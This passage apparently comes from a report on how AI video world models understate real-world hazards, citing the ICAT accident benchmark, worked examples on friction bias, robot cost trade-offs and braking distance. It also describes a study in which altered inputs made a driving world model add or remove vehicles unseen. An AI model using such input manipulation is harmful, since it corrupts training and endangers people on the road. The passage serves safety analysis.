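For example, suppose the friction coefficient of a wet road is 0.4, but it averages 0.7 in the generated worlds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating friction from one world gives an expected squared error of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Using a million worlds reduces this only to 0.09, because more practice averages out the random differences between worlds but not the bias they share.

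### Simulated accidents that come out too mild

Current video models seem to consistently understate hazards. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 909 test cases built from accident reports and safety guidance for homes, laboratories and factories. Each case gives a video generator a picture of the scene and an instruction for a robot to do something risky, without mentioning the likely result. In one example, the robot drops frozen food into hot oil, which can cause violent splattering and even a fire, but several models showed ordinary cooking.

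For each case, the researchers collected eight clips from each of six generators and kept each generator's best one. Human judges then checked whether that clip preserved the scene, showed the risky action and ended in the right kind of accident at about the right severity. Veo 3.1 did all three in 13.3% of cases, Sora 2 did in 7.4%, and the other four generators never did.

Scores were low even when the clips showed the risky action. Veo's best clip got both the scene and the action right in 515 cases, and showed the right outcome in 23.5% of them. Three open-weight generators each got the scene and action right in more than 200 cases, but showed no sign of the documented accident in any of them.

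The companies' restrictions may explain part of the mildness. Sora 2 refused 42% of the requests, and Google's service rewrites prompts before Veo receives them. But the three open-weight generators ran without such filters and did worse. When Lai and colleagues described the accident in the prompt, the same systems could show many of the hazards, so they can evidently show a fire without being able to predict when one will start.

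A stronger objection is that risky actions don't always cause accidents. If frozen food in hot oil starts a fire one time in ten, a perfect predictor should show a fire in only a tenth of its clips. At least one of eight clips would then show it

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

of the time. The benchmark does not give the real frequency of each accident, so it can't show exactly how much the models underestimate the danger. Some clips may also have ended before the accident had time to happen. Still, it would be surprising if these explained why three generators missed the documented accident in every qualifying case.

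Other mistakes are less specific to accidents. Tran describes a study of world models for driving and robotics in which cars swerved for no physical reason, objects passed through barriers and some collisions had no visible effect. No model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria.

### Why these errors affect misuse and accidents differently

Someone who wants to use a world model to plan a disaster needs it to predict disasters accurately. A model that shows dangerous actions ending harmlessly would be a poor guide. This need for accuracy particularly limits simulations of weapons tests and of attacks on industrial plants. It offers less protection against a drone that only has to navigate.

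Saboteurs are also an exception, because they may want a model to be wrong. Tran reports a February 2026 study in which researchers altered the inputs to a world model for driving, so that it added or removed vehicles while the video still looked normal. The attack worked in up to 55% of trials. Training a driving system on the corrupted videos made its planning about 20% worse.

Accidents become more likely when a system relies on a world model that underestimates danger. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a fire and 4 to the delay from thawing food. If putting frozen food in hot oil causes a fire 1% of the time, the expected penalty is 10, and the robot should thaw the food first. But if its world model shows a fire only a fifth as often, the expected penalty appears to be 2, and the robot puts the food straight in the oil.

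Testing may not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains in a world model which underestimates skidding in the rain. If developers then test the car in the same model, it will get a good score for driving too fast. The distance a braking car needs to stop is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction of the road and g is the strength of gravity. At 20 metres per second, a car that has learned from worlds with a friction of 0.7 expects to stop in 29 metres. On a real road with a friction of 0.4 it needs 51 metres. If an obstacle is 29 metres away, the car will still be moving at about 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour) when it hits it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use.

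Such accidents could kill people, but few would be catastrophic. A car crash or kitchen fire harms the people nearby and then ends. If ten million household robots each caused one death per 10,000 years of use, they would kill about a thousand people a year. That would be a serious safety problem, though road traffic already kills more than a million people a year. Because the deaths would happen over time, people could notice the pattern and withdraw the robots. A shared flaw could make many machines fail on the same day, such as during the first heavy snow of winter, but the failures would usually stop once owners switched the machines off.

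The exceptions are accidents whose effects spread. A robot that misjudged a hazard in a laboratory holding dangerous viruses might start an outbreak, and a military that trusted a flawed simulation might start a war it expected to win quickly. Zhang and colleagues warn that simulated environments can make a weapon or plan look more ready than it is, especially when an enemy uses deception or interferes with sensors. According to Tran, the US Defense Department's manual for testing autonomous systems requires trials under hostile conditions but does not address whether the simulation a system trained in was accurate.
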